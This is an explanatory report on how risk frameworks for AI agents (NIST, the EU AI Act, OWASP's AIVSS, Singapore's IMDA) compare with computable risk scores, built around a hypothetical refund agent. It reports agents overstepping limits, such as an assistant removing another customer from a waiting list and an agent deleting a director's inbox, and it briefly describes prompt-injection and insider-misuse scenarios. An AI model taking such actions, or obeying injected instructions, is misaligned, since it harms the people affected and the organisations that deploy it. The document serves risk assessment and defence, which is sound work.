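# From Risk Frameworks to Risk Scores for AI Agents

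## What is the difference between a risk framework and a risk score?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or moving money. As companies began to use agents, security agencies, standards groups and regulators published a good deal of guidance on the risks. Most of it consists of frameworks, which are organised lists of what can go wrong or what an organisation should do about it. A company can follow a framework fully and still not know which of its two agents is riskier. A risk score is a narrower tool. It is a value that a stated procedure produces from stated inputs, so two people who enter the same facts about an agent get the same result.

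### What makes an agent risky

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is, so it works from features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Such an agent has a model at its centre, instructions in plain language, tools that connect it to other systems, and often a memory. The system around it includes controls, such as a rule that a person must approve certain actions, and logs of what the agent did.

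IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions for them. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. One programming agent might see only file names and need approval to open any file. Another might browse the web, write code and deploy it without supervision. Both could run on the same model, so testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

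In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also emphasize that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs software patches can write to any file on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

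The model matters too. A weak one misreads requests, and most are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. But a bad decision does harm only if the agent has permission to act on it. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, 2026) describes an assistant that reserved gym classes for its user beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The model made that choice, but the other customer lost a place because the assistant could also change other people's entries.

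### The refund agent

Later sections apply several of their scoring methods to the same test case, a hypothetical customer-service agent with the properties below.

| Property | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Reads | Customer messages and order records |
| Refunds | Issues refunds up to $200 without approval and escalates larger ones |
| Email | Can send it |
| Memory | Within a session only |
| Logs | Partial |
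| Identity | One fixed service account (a login that belongs to software, not to a person) |
| Other agents | Works with none |
| Own configuration | Cannot change it |

This agent is modest, but attackers can reach it and it can do damage in two ways. Anyone can write to it, so anyone can attempt a prompt injection. The $200 limit applies to each refund, not to the total, so 500 wrongful refunds at the limit would cost $100,000. The agent's emails also can't be recalled once customers receive them, and IMDA's example of an action that is harder to reverse than moving a meeting is sending a message to an outside party.

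The refund agent gets some protection from working alone, but perhaps less than it seems. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, then moves through a poorly partitioned environment to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Likelihood, severity and what controls leave behind

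Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. IMDA's factors for severity are access to sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and how hard those actions are to reverse. Its factors for likelihood are the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. Access to external systems is a factor for both, since an outside connection can leak private data and let in hostile text.

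Many organisations rate impact and likelihood on short scales. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) recommends five-point scales and applies them to two hypothetical systems. For an agent that researches topics on the web, it rates prompt injection through malicious websites at 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. This risk needs controls because the imagined company acts on any risk that scores at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Of the 38 risks that apply to the research agent, 10 meet that threshold. For an agent that builds web apps, 25 of 48 meet the threshold set by a second company. Part of the difference arises because the second company is more cautious and sets its likelihood threshold at 3, so the counts don't measure the agents alone.

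Inherent risk is the risk before controls are applied, and residual risk is what remains afterward. Khoo and colleagues consider residual risk intrinsically hard to identify. A filter trained on past prompt injections may miss a new kind, and two capabilities that each looked tolerable alone can be dangerous together.

Inherent risk depends on what an assessor counts as a control. The refund agent's $200 limit, for example, could be treated as a control or as part of the agent. An assessor who treats it as a control has to consider an agent that can issue refunds of any size, and will rate the inherent severity high. An assessor who treats it as part of the agent considers only refunds of up to $200 each. The two could agree on every fact and on the residual risk, and still record different inherent risks.

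### Tool misuse as an entry, a duty and a number

Tool misuse is a good example because it appears in almost all of this literature. The refund agent, for instance, might refund an order that arrived safely because a customer's message contained a hidden instruction.

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm or attack that can occur. The security community OWASP (2025) published one in December 2025, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entry ASI02 is "tool misuse and exploitation", which Microsoft summarises as the misuse of legitimate tools through routes such as unsafe chaining or ambiguous instructions. A security team can check whether the entry applies to a given agent, but the same entry applies to the refund agent and to an agent that trades shares with a company's reserves.

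A governance framework sets out the processes, roles and controls an organisation should have, so it treats tool misuse as a set of duties. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, log tool use in a form people can read, cut an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and require human approval for high-stakes actions. An auditor can check all of this. The refund agent would do reasonably well on approval, since larger refunds go to a person, but badly on logging. The audit would produce a list of duties met and unmet, and an agent that can move $2 million might have the same list. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which assumes that someone can already tell which tasks those are.

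AIVSS, the scoring system for agent vulnerabilities that OWASP also maintains, turns tool misuse into a number. In the worked example in version 0.8, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that is open to the internet and has access to a company's internal code-generation tools, and the agent infects internal systems. The assessor starts with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The CVSS score here is 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum. The assessor then rates ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each, for a total of 9 out of 10. A further factor of 0.97 means that somebody has demonstrated the attack but it is not yet in active use. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.9 and 0.97 gives about 0.52, and adding that to 9.4 gives a final score of 9.9 after rounding.

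Anyone who repeats the calculation with those inputs will get 9.9, which is all that "computable" means here. Two assessors may still disagree about the inputs, and a repeatable procedure can still give a wrong score. For example, AIVSS accounts for controls with a multiplier that nobody has yet measured. If the company can show strong, tested mitigations, the assessor multiplies the inherent risk score of 9.9 by 0.67 to get a residual score of 6.6, which lowers the rating from "critical" to "medium". OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on and that data from real deployments should correct.

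Many organisations would rather have a risk tier, one of a few ordered classes such as low, medium and high. A tier may or may not be computable. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the high tier. That rule leaves no room for discretion once the ratings are made. For companies that use AIVSS, OWASP proposes that a committee review the scores, add its own qualitative judgement, and class each system as high, moderate or low risk, so two committees given the same information could reach different classes.

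### A flaw, an agent or an action

The 9.9 score applies to one way of attacking one agent. AIVSS scores each flaw separately, so an agent with five known flaws has five scores, and OWASP tells assessors not to average them.

TrustX scores the whole agent, and so does *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a "bill of materials" that records what an agent consists of and what it may do. Its score has six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to the outside, its memory, and weaknesses in governance such as missing logs or no emergency stop. An agent with no known flaws can still score badly because of what it could do if something went wrong.

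A single action can also have a score. *AURA* (2025) scores an action in its context on each of several dimensions, then gives it one overall score. Suppose the refund agent is about to pay $15 for a parcel that the order record shows as lost. An hour later, it is about to pay $195 in response to a demand in a message, although the order record shows a normal delivery. The agent, tool and permission are the same both times, so a score for the whole agent would be the same too, and only a score for the action can distinguish the two payments.

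A rating also changes for different reasons depending on whether it applies to a flaw or a whole agent. If engineers fix a flaw, its score no longer applies, but the agent keeps all its powers and probably its tier. If a manager raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the agent becomes more dangerous even though no new flaw has appeared. A flaw's score of 9.9 and an agent's high tier therefore measure different things, and it makes little sense to ask which is worse.

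### What people want scores for

Approval is the most obvious use. OWASP wants a system's risk class to determine how deep the pre-release review goes, whether the system needs extra adversarial testing, and whether the decision goes up to a senior board. Liu and colleagues assign documentation and audit logs to their bottom tier, a kill switch and closer monitoring to the middle, and third-party validation to the top.

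A score can help security teams decide what kind of repair to make, as well as what to repair first. In one AIVSS example, an attacker slowly shifts the goal of an online assistant over many conversations. This rates only 2.1 as an ordinary software flaw, but the agent's traits raise the score to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the company should limit the agent's autonomy and memory before it works on the flaw.

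Companies can also use scores to decide how much an agent may do alone. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA includes in its framework, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. These scores apply to types of action, a level between the whole agent and the single action. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licences, and its case shows that a company can use such scores in practice. But it gives no error rates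 by tier, so we can't tell whether it assigned requests to the right tiers.

A more modest use of a score is to monitor agents. *AgentRiskBOM* presents its score as a way to sort agents, show what drives their risk and detect when a deployment has drifted from what people approved. The paper leaves the final judgement to experts.

Insurers want the most from a score because they have to set a premium, and neither a 9.9 nor a place in the high tier converts into a sum of money. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the policies they already sell expose them to risks from agents, and that exposure is largely unpriced. Rune Kvist, whose start-up AIUC pairs insurance with a standard for agents, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", since insurers can insist on certain steps before certification. The actuary Li, in *The New Liability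 Surface of AI Agents*, considers the pricing unsettled. In one of Li's examples, an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and it was not straightforward to work out what the agent had done and why. Thin records and behaviour that varies from run to run make it hard to estimate how often such losses will happen. An underwriter would have the same trouble with the refund agent, which has only partial logs.

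## Why do taxonomies and governance frameworks stop short of a number?

NIST, the US standards institute, defines risk as likelihood combined with severity in *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of its AI framework. The EU's AI Act defines it in almost the same way. An organisation that follows either document could, in principle, estimate a probability and a severity for its agent and combine them. Neither document gives a method for doing this, and nor do the other well-known ones, although some of those contain parts of a scale.

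### NIST leaves both sides of the comparison blank

The NIST framework is voluntary and applies to AI of every kind. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it identifies, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. For the refund agent, one company might write "unlikely, moderate". Another might write that 2 in every 1,000 tickets will end in a wrongful refund, averaging $120. Both would have done what NIST asks, but nobody could compare their results.

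Under "measure", the organisation chooses metrics for those risks, starting with the most significant, and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. The methods can be quantitative, qualitative or a mixture. Some of this is quite demanding, since organisations should test a system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and report how uncertain their measurements are. But under the item on security, they need only evaluate and document the system's security. The item on safety comes closest to a calculation, because the system's residual risk must not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation supplies both quantities.

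NIST deliberately does not set a risk tolerance. It considers acceptable risk highly specific to the application and expects it to change as systems, policies and norms do. It also accepts that a risk framework may not be usable yet in some contexts, because people haven't worked out how to specify tolerance there.

This is a good reason to have no universal pass mark, but it doesn't explain why there is no score. Two companies can agree that an agent rates 7 out of 10 and disagree about whether to deploy it. NIST more likely offered no score because AI risk was hard to measure. According to its framework, there was no consensus on robust ways to do so. A company that builds on somebody else's model may not know which metrics the developer used, and laboratory results may not hold in operation. When a system replaces human work, someone also has to measure how well people did that work. An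 agent's wrongful-refund rate of 1 per cent could be better or worse than that of the staff who used to handle refunds, and the company may never have counted their errors.

### ISO certifies the process and the EU classifies the use

Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The standard requires a risk assessment process that can give consistent and comparable results when repeated, but each company designs its own process and picks its own criteria. The results therefore need only be comparable within that company, and two certified companies could rate the refund agent on different scales.

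The AI Act sorts AI systems into classes, mainly by use. People usually draw these as a pyramid with four levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. The high-risk class covers safety components of certain regulated products, plus a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring of individuals. An agent that filters job applications is on the list even if it can't send an email. The refund agent almost certainly isn't, and the main duty that applies to it is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. An agent that moves $2 million of a company's own money between accounts probably wouldn't be on the list either.

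The Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not to rank agents by how much damage they could do. A company that loses its own money through an agent's mistake has mostly harmed itself, so that loss is largely outside the Act's purpose. A law also has to let companies know in advance which duties apply to them, and a court can decide whether an agent is used for hiring more easily than whether its risk is 6.8 out of 10.

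The Act does require numbers for high-risk systems. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Since the provider sets the thresholds, this is close to NIST's inequality, but with legal penalties.

### The AI Act's compute threshold

The Act also includes a numerical threshold that anyone with the right records can check. Under the text adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common way to estimate this total is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trained on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^24, which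 is under the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it comes to 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. Two engineers with the same training records should get nearly the same answer without having to rate anything from 1 to 5.

Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capability, which is in turn a proxy for the harm the model could do. The Act therefore lets providers contest the presumption and lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

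The proxy is weaker still for agents, because the calculation doesn't include tools, permissions or supervision. The refund agent and the agent with $2 million would have the same figure if they ran on the same model. The threshold may well still serve its intended purpose of helping a regulator decide which model developers to watch.

### Lists of threats

Security taxonomies describe what an attacker could do. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A defender can use it to look up how prompt injection works. But the chance that an injection succeeds against a particular agent depends on who can write to that agent and what protects it, and a shared catalogue can't contain that information.

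The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications also doesn't provide a risk score. OWASP released it with a practical guide to securing agents, a reference document on threats and a practice application called FinBot, all of which help teams find and fix problems. OWASP has a separate project, AIVSS, for ratings.

MAESTRO, a threat model published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, examines the particular system more closely. An analyst splits the system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the surrounding ecosystem of agents, and looks for threats within and between layers. The analyst then weighs each threat by likelihood and impact. That step could be the basis for a score, but MAESTRO leaves the scale to the analyst. Similarly, the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners issued in May 2026 contains no procedure for rating a task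 as low-risk.

The most recent government work is another taxonomy. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI with a focus on agents, open for comment until December 18. NIST wants the draft to establish a common language for later standards and practice guides on assessing security, and leaves the assessment itself to those documents. This order makes sense because two teams can't compare how often an attack happens until they mean the same thing by its name.

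### Two scales and no total

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, by Khoo and colleagues, contains most of a scoring method. It starts from what an agent can do, such as running code or making payments. It links each capability to risks in a shared register, and each risk to recommended controls. A company then uses five-point ratings and its own thresholds to decide which risks need those controls.

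One such risk for the agent that builds web apps is that it overwrites or deletes a database. This risk scores 3 for impact, because the app only reaches a test environment, and 4 for likelihood, because another coding tool had already done it. Both ratings meet that company's thresholds of 3.

The framework never combines the two ratings. It produces a list of risks to treat and a list of controls to apply, with 17 controls for the research agent's ten risks. This suits a governance team that wants to give developers a to-do list, but the thresholds can have odd results. The research agent's company sets them at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a catastrophic risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would drop out, while a middling risk rated 3 and 4 would stay. Multiplying the ratings would rank the catastrophic risk higher, at 15 against 12. Neither order is obviously right, since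 the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they show which risk is rated higher but not by how much. But with thresholds, a team can keep one risk and drop the other without ever discussing which should come first.

Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to validate the risks and controls empirically.

### OWASP combines votes with incidents

Estimating likelihood from evidence requires data on incidents, and for a long time there was too little. OWASP's other list, the Top 10 for applications built on language models, relied entirely on practitioners' judgement until 2026. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the new edition was the first in three years with enough data to affect the ranking. OWASP (2026) describes the result as community expertise tested against thousands of real incidents.

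The project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 records (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort. The final ranking gives the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. The project's leaders said they gave the data less weight because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data could wrongly override the collective judgement. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely.

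| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agree |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agree closely |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

The result for prompt injection is the most surprising. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any highly ranked risk with few recorded incidents. Testing it would require comparing well-defended systems with poorly defended ones. Misinformation has the widest gap in the other direction, according to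 Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP thinks practitioners underrate it, because a confident wrong answer can now trigger a tool call, where it once only misled a reader.

The weights alone don't determine the order. They are only part of an aggregation rule, the formula that turns several ratings into one. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of plain ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which Invicti describes as the one entry where vote and data fully agree, would have scored 2 and taken first place. It came second, so the project must have combined something other than plain ranks, and anyone repeating the calculation would need to know what.

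A more serious limit is that nobody can turn 6,639 incidents into a probability without knowing how many applications were running and for how long. A record in a vulnerability database may also describe a flaw that never caused a loss. And the ranking covers the whole field, so prompt injection comes first and excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) comes third for every application, including the refund agent.

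The three-quarters weight also suggests why committees find it easier to agree on lists than on weights. Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and one who worries about misinformation could probably accept seeing it ranked seventh. Getting the same people to agree that misinformation should count 0.4 times as much as prompt injection would be much harder, and the evidence couldn't yet settle the question. The contributors to AIVSS did agree on a multiplier for controls, but they had to call it provisional.

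Even the contents of a list can be contentious. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now has a notice that the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision, which is in progress, would change which harms the framework mentions but not how anyone measures them.

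### Agents change after the assessment

NIST warns that a risk measurement early in a system's life may differ from a later one, because some risks are hidden at first and grow as the system adapts. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, went further, telling ReversingLabs that a reviewer can inspect and approve ordinary software because it is fixed, but nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run.

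This is a better argument against certifying an agent's behaviour than against scoring its risk. A score that depends only on the refund agent's permissions would stay valid until somebody changes them. An estimate of how often the agent misbehaves would go out of date, since the vendor may update the model and attackers may find new tricks. Liu and colleagues tell users of TrustX to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Reassessment makes a score more work to maintain, but the score can still be computed.

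### Is a poor number worse than none?

The frameworks may have good reason to stop short of a number. NIST warns that measurements can oversimplify, and that people can game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. For example, if a score counted the refund agent's tools, an engineer could lower it by merging the refund and email tools into one, without changing what the agent can do.

OWASP's data shows how a number could mislead. Ranking risks by incident count would have dropped prompt injection from the top ten, although such a ranking looks more objective than a vote. If OWASP is right that defences kept the count low, a company that followed the ranking might have cut those defences.

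Some information may not fit into a score. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) defines qualitative information as information that can't be meaningfully reduced to a set of metrics. For the refund agent, this might include how customers would feel about a machine accusing them of fraud. A reader who saw only the total score wouldn't know this had been left out.

Companies can also manage some risks without estimating how likely they are. OWASP advises developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool it. If the company capped the refund agent's total payments at $2,000 a day, it could lose no more than that in refunds on any day, however often attacks succeeded. This maximum loss is still a number, but it comes from a limit the company set and requires no incident data.

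Describing risk in words still requires a judgement about quantities. A committee that calls an agent "low-risk" has estimated likelihood and severity, but outsiders can't check the estimate. A missing number can also mislead, which is why NIST adds that failure to measure a risk implies neither that it is high nor that it is low. And a company with forty agents and time to review only five will rank them somehow, even without scores. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* proposes quantitative assessment as a complement to existing regulation, which seems about right. NIST had little choice but to stop short of a number because it was writing in 2023 for every kind of AI and user, whereas a company comparing its own agents in 2026 has a narrower problem and more evidence.

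### Do the critics show what is missing?

People who propose a new method have an incentive to find gaps in the old ones, so it is worth checking their complaints against the documents.

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, argue that NIST's functions lack operational metrics for safe tool use, resistance to prompt injection and collusion between agents. They don't go through the framework item by item, but its text supports their claim, since the security item contains no metric. Their fairness example shows why agreed metrics matter. Two models can both be called fair when one gives different groups favourable decisions at equal rates and the other makes errors at equal rates across groups.

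Their broader complaint, that existing governance is largely static, is less convincing. NIST calls for continuous risk management and for monitoring in production. The AI Act requires logs, human oversight and monitoring after release for high-risk systems, and the people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. As a remedy, Khan and colleagues propose a "Risk Coverage Score" that aggregates signals such as time to detect a problem, success in containing it and the severity of the remaining harm. The passage that introduces the score gives no formula, so a reader can't tell how it combines measurements in different units.

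Liu and colleagues say the gap exists because most guidance is voluntary and much of it predates agents. The first reason doesn't explain a missing number, because CVSS is also voluntary and produces one. The second is partly true. The AI Act came before agents were widespread, but its definition of an AI system covers them, because it includes software that operates with varying levels of autonomy and influences physical or virtual environments. Liu and colleagues' firmest evidence is from banking, where they report that US guidance on model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. They also write that recent work on agents tends to offer tests or opinions instead of a repeatable way to classify them. But by July 2026 more methods existed than they suggest, since their own survey includes AURA, which scores risk, and a Cloud Security Alliance method that assesses capabilities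 on four dimensions.

Khoo and colleagues give NIST and the AI Act one sentence, saying that both set out principles without specific technical measures. Their comparison table covers three other frameworks, which they rated themselves. They find MAESTRO and similar methods too complex for developers without security training, but their citation for MAESTRO is to a different paper, about how teams of agents cope with faulty members. They are more convincing on "dimensional governance", a proposal to track an agent's authority, autonomy and accountability and to add controls when it crosses a threshold. Such thresholds are hard to calibrate, as they say, but so are the thresholds of 3 and 4 in their own worked examples.

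## What must a framework add before a score can be computed?

A score needs eight parts, and the thresholds in Khoo and colleagues' examples are only the sixth. Someone first has to define what the score applies to, choose indicators that an assessor can observe, write a rule for rating each one, work out what type of scale the ratings form, and choose an aggregation rule. After setting thresholds tied to decisions, they need a rule for missing data and re-scoring. Finally, they have to calibrate the score by checking it against how often harm occurs and how large it is. Excessive permissions appear in most lists of agent risks, so they are a good example for illustrating all eight parts.

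### What counts as excessive?

Social scientists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that evaluating AI poses the same problem. They recommend that researchers start with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a term, then narrow it to an explicit definition and name the indicators that will stand for it. After that, researchers write the guidelines and scoring rules that produce measurements. Separating these steps lets people debate the definition without having to understand the instruments.

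"Excessive permissions" is still a background concept. Researchers have narrowed it in different ways, so an agent could do well on one measure and badly on another. *FORTIS* (2026) measures whether agents pick more powerful tools than they need during ordinary work. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists several other measures: GrantBox covers the misuse of privileges under attack, Ajar covers the privilege that a defence leaves open, and AuthBench tests models on writing a minimal set of permissions.

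*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of over-privileged tool choice. An agent's choice is over-privileged if a lower-privilege tool could also complete the task and the agent hasn't yet ruled that tool out. The researchers tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could complete it, although the lower-privilege tools sometimes failed temporarily, for example with a connection error. The main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while lower-privilege options remained. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9 per cent of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in under 10 per cent. All four models have since had successors. Tool failures made over-privileged choices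 more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 35 tasks after trying two lower-privilege tools.

This rate describes how a model behaves when it has a choice. The refund agent has one tool for refunds and one for email, so it has little choice, and a low rate wouldn't show whether its $200 limit is higher than the job requires. For a score of the whole agent, a simpler definition works better, namely the permissions the agent has but its job doesn't need.

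### From permissions to a rating

Suppose an administrator sets up a copy of the refund agent with eight permissions on its service account. The job needs only five: reading messages, reading orders, issuing refunds, sending email and escalating cases to a person. The other three allow the copy to edit order records, delete them and export the customer list. An assessor can observe the number of spare permissions (three), their share of the total (37.5 per cent) and the worst action any of them allows.

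Counts are easy to collect but can mislead. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores 17 agents in a simulated inventory, adding 0.5 to an agent's tool score for each read-only tool. One agent has 60 read-only tools, for a raw score of 30, capped at 20. The agent that executes trades has a tool score of only 13. Its other ratings still put it in the top tier, but a score based on tools alone would rank it below the agent that can only read.

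A rule based on the worst spare permission avoids this. For example, an agent could get a 1 if it has no spare permissions, a 2 if its spare permissions only let it read non-sensitive data, and a 3 if any of them lets it change, delete or export something. The copy gets a 3. The drawback is that it would still get a 3 if the administrator removed two of the three spare permissions and left the one for editing records.

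Assessors also have to agree on what the job needs. One assessor might count editing order records as part of the job, since somebody has to mark an order as refunded. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the risk consultant Talbot (2017) expects independent teams to reach similar rankings if the risks and rating levels are precisely defined, and considers agreement unlikely otherwise. That seems plausible, but only tests with real assessors can show how similar the rankings are.

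### What kind of number is a 3?

The copy has three spare permissions and a permissions rating of 3, but these are different kinds of number. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales into four types by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. He wrote after a British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without agreeing on what measurement meant.

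| Scale | What the numbers convey | Change that loses nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Swapping any labels | ID number of a service account |
| Ordinal | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Permissions rating from 1 to 3 |
| Interval | Order and distance | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | Date of the last permissions review |
| Ratio | Order, distance and proportion | Multiplying by a positive constant | Number of spare permissions |

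Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which have a different ratio. Ordinal scales, such as Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals, give only the order of the items and not the size of the differences between them.

Many agent ratings look like ratio scales but are probably ordinal. In the experiment on showing agents the privilege of their tools, some tools that write data are labeled "cost 4/10" and some that administer a system are labeled "8/10", but it is hard to say what the administrative tools have twice as much of.

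When ordinal ratings are added up, the ranking of agents can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose agent P is rated 3, 1 and 1 for permissions, exposure and reversibility, and agent Q is rated 2 on all three. Q has the higher total, 6 to 5. Because the ratings are ordinal, an organisation could call the top level 6 instead of 3 without changing what it means, and P would then have the higher total, 8 to 6.

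| Rule | P and Q with levels 1, 2, 3 | P and Q with levels 1, 2, 6 | Riskier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 and 6 | 8 and 6 | Q, then P |
| Product | 3 and 8 | 6 and 8 | Q both times |
| Maximum | 3 and 2 | 6 and 2 | P both times |
| Median | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Q both times |

The relabelling reverses the order by sum, although the agents haven't changed. It doesn't change the order by product, but if the top level were 9, P's product would be 9, which is higher than Q's. The orders by maximum and by median stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order, as long as all three ratings use the same labels. But the maximum and the median rank the two agents differently. So Stevens's theory can rule out some formulas for ordinal ratings, but it gives no basis for choosing between the rest.

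Labels vary in practice too. According to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the oil industry magazine JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 papers that rated risks by likelihood and consequence. Twenty-five gave higher numbers to worse risks and five gave lower ones. The direction of the scale can change the ranking when someone multiplies the ratings. On a five-point scale where 5 is worst, a risk rated 5 and 1 has a product of 5, so it ranks below a risk rated 3 and 3, which has a product of 9. If 1 is worst instead, the first risk is rated 1 and 5 and the second is still rated 3 and 3. The products don't change, but a lower product now means a more serious risk, so the first risk ranks above the second.

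Stevens called arithmetic on ordinal ratings "illegal" but granted it "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to useful results. He noted that averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians reject his typology altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply it ignore both the original criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. But defending an agent score on pragmatic grounds would require evidence that agents with higher totals cause more harm.

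Another option is to choose labels that reflect the real distances between levels. Each likelihood category in the UK's National Risk Register covers probabilities about five times as high as the category below. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) suggested labelling such levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and found in online experiments that labels of this kind helped people compare risks. If each level for P and Q were five times as bad as the one below, their sums would be 27 and 15, and P would clearly be riskier. But it is hard to find out whether each level is in fact five times as bad.

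### Which low ratings can offset a high one?

Adding ratings together lets an agent make up for dangerous permissions by being safe in other ways, at a fixed rate set by the weights. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how much it could damage) and how quickly its policy changes, then takes a weighted average. Each institution chooses its own weights. An agent with ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 1 scores 2.25 with equal weights, but 2.6 with weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1. The proposed threshold for mandatory controls is 2.5, so two banks that give an agent the same ratings could reach different conclusions about whether it needs those controls.

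Adding ratings together can hide an extreme one, because low ratings offset it. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores "skills", which are packages of instructions that an agent can load. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. The formula doubles the ratings for instruction fidelity risk, blast radius and chain amplification, multiplies the other two by 1.5, and divides the total by 2.7 to give a score out of 10. A skill rated 3 for blast radius and 0 on everything else scores 2.2, while a skill rated 1 on every dimension scores 3.3, and both count as benign.

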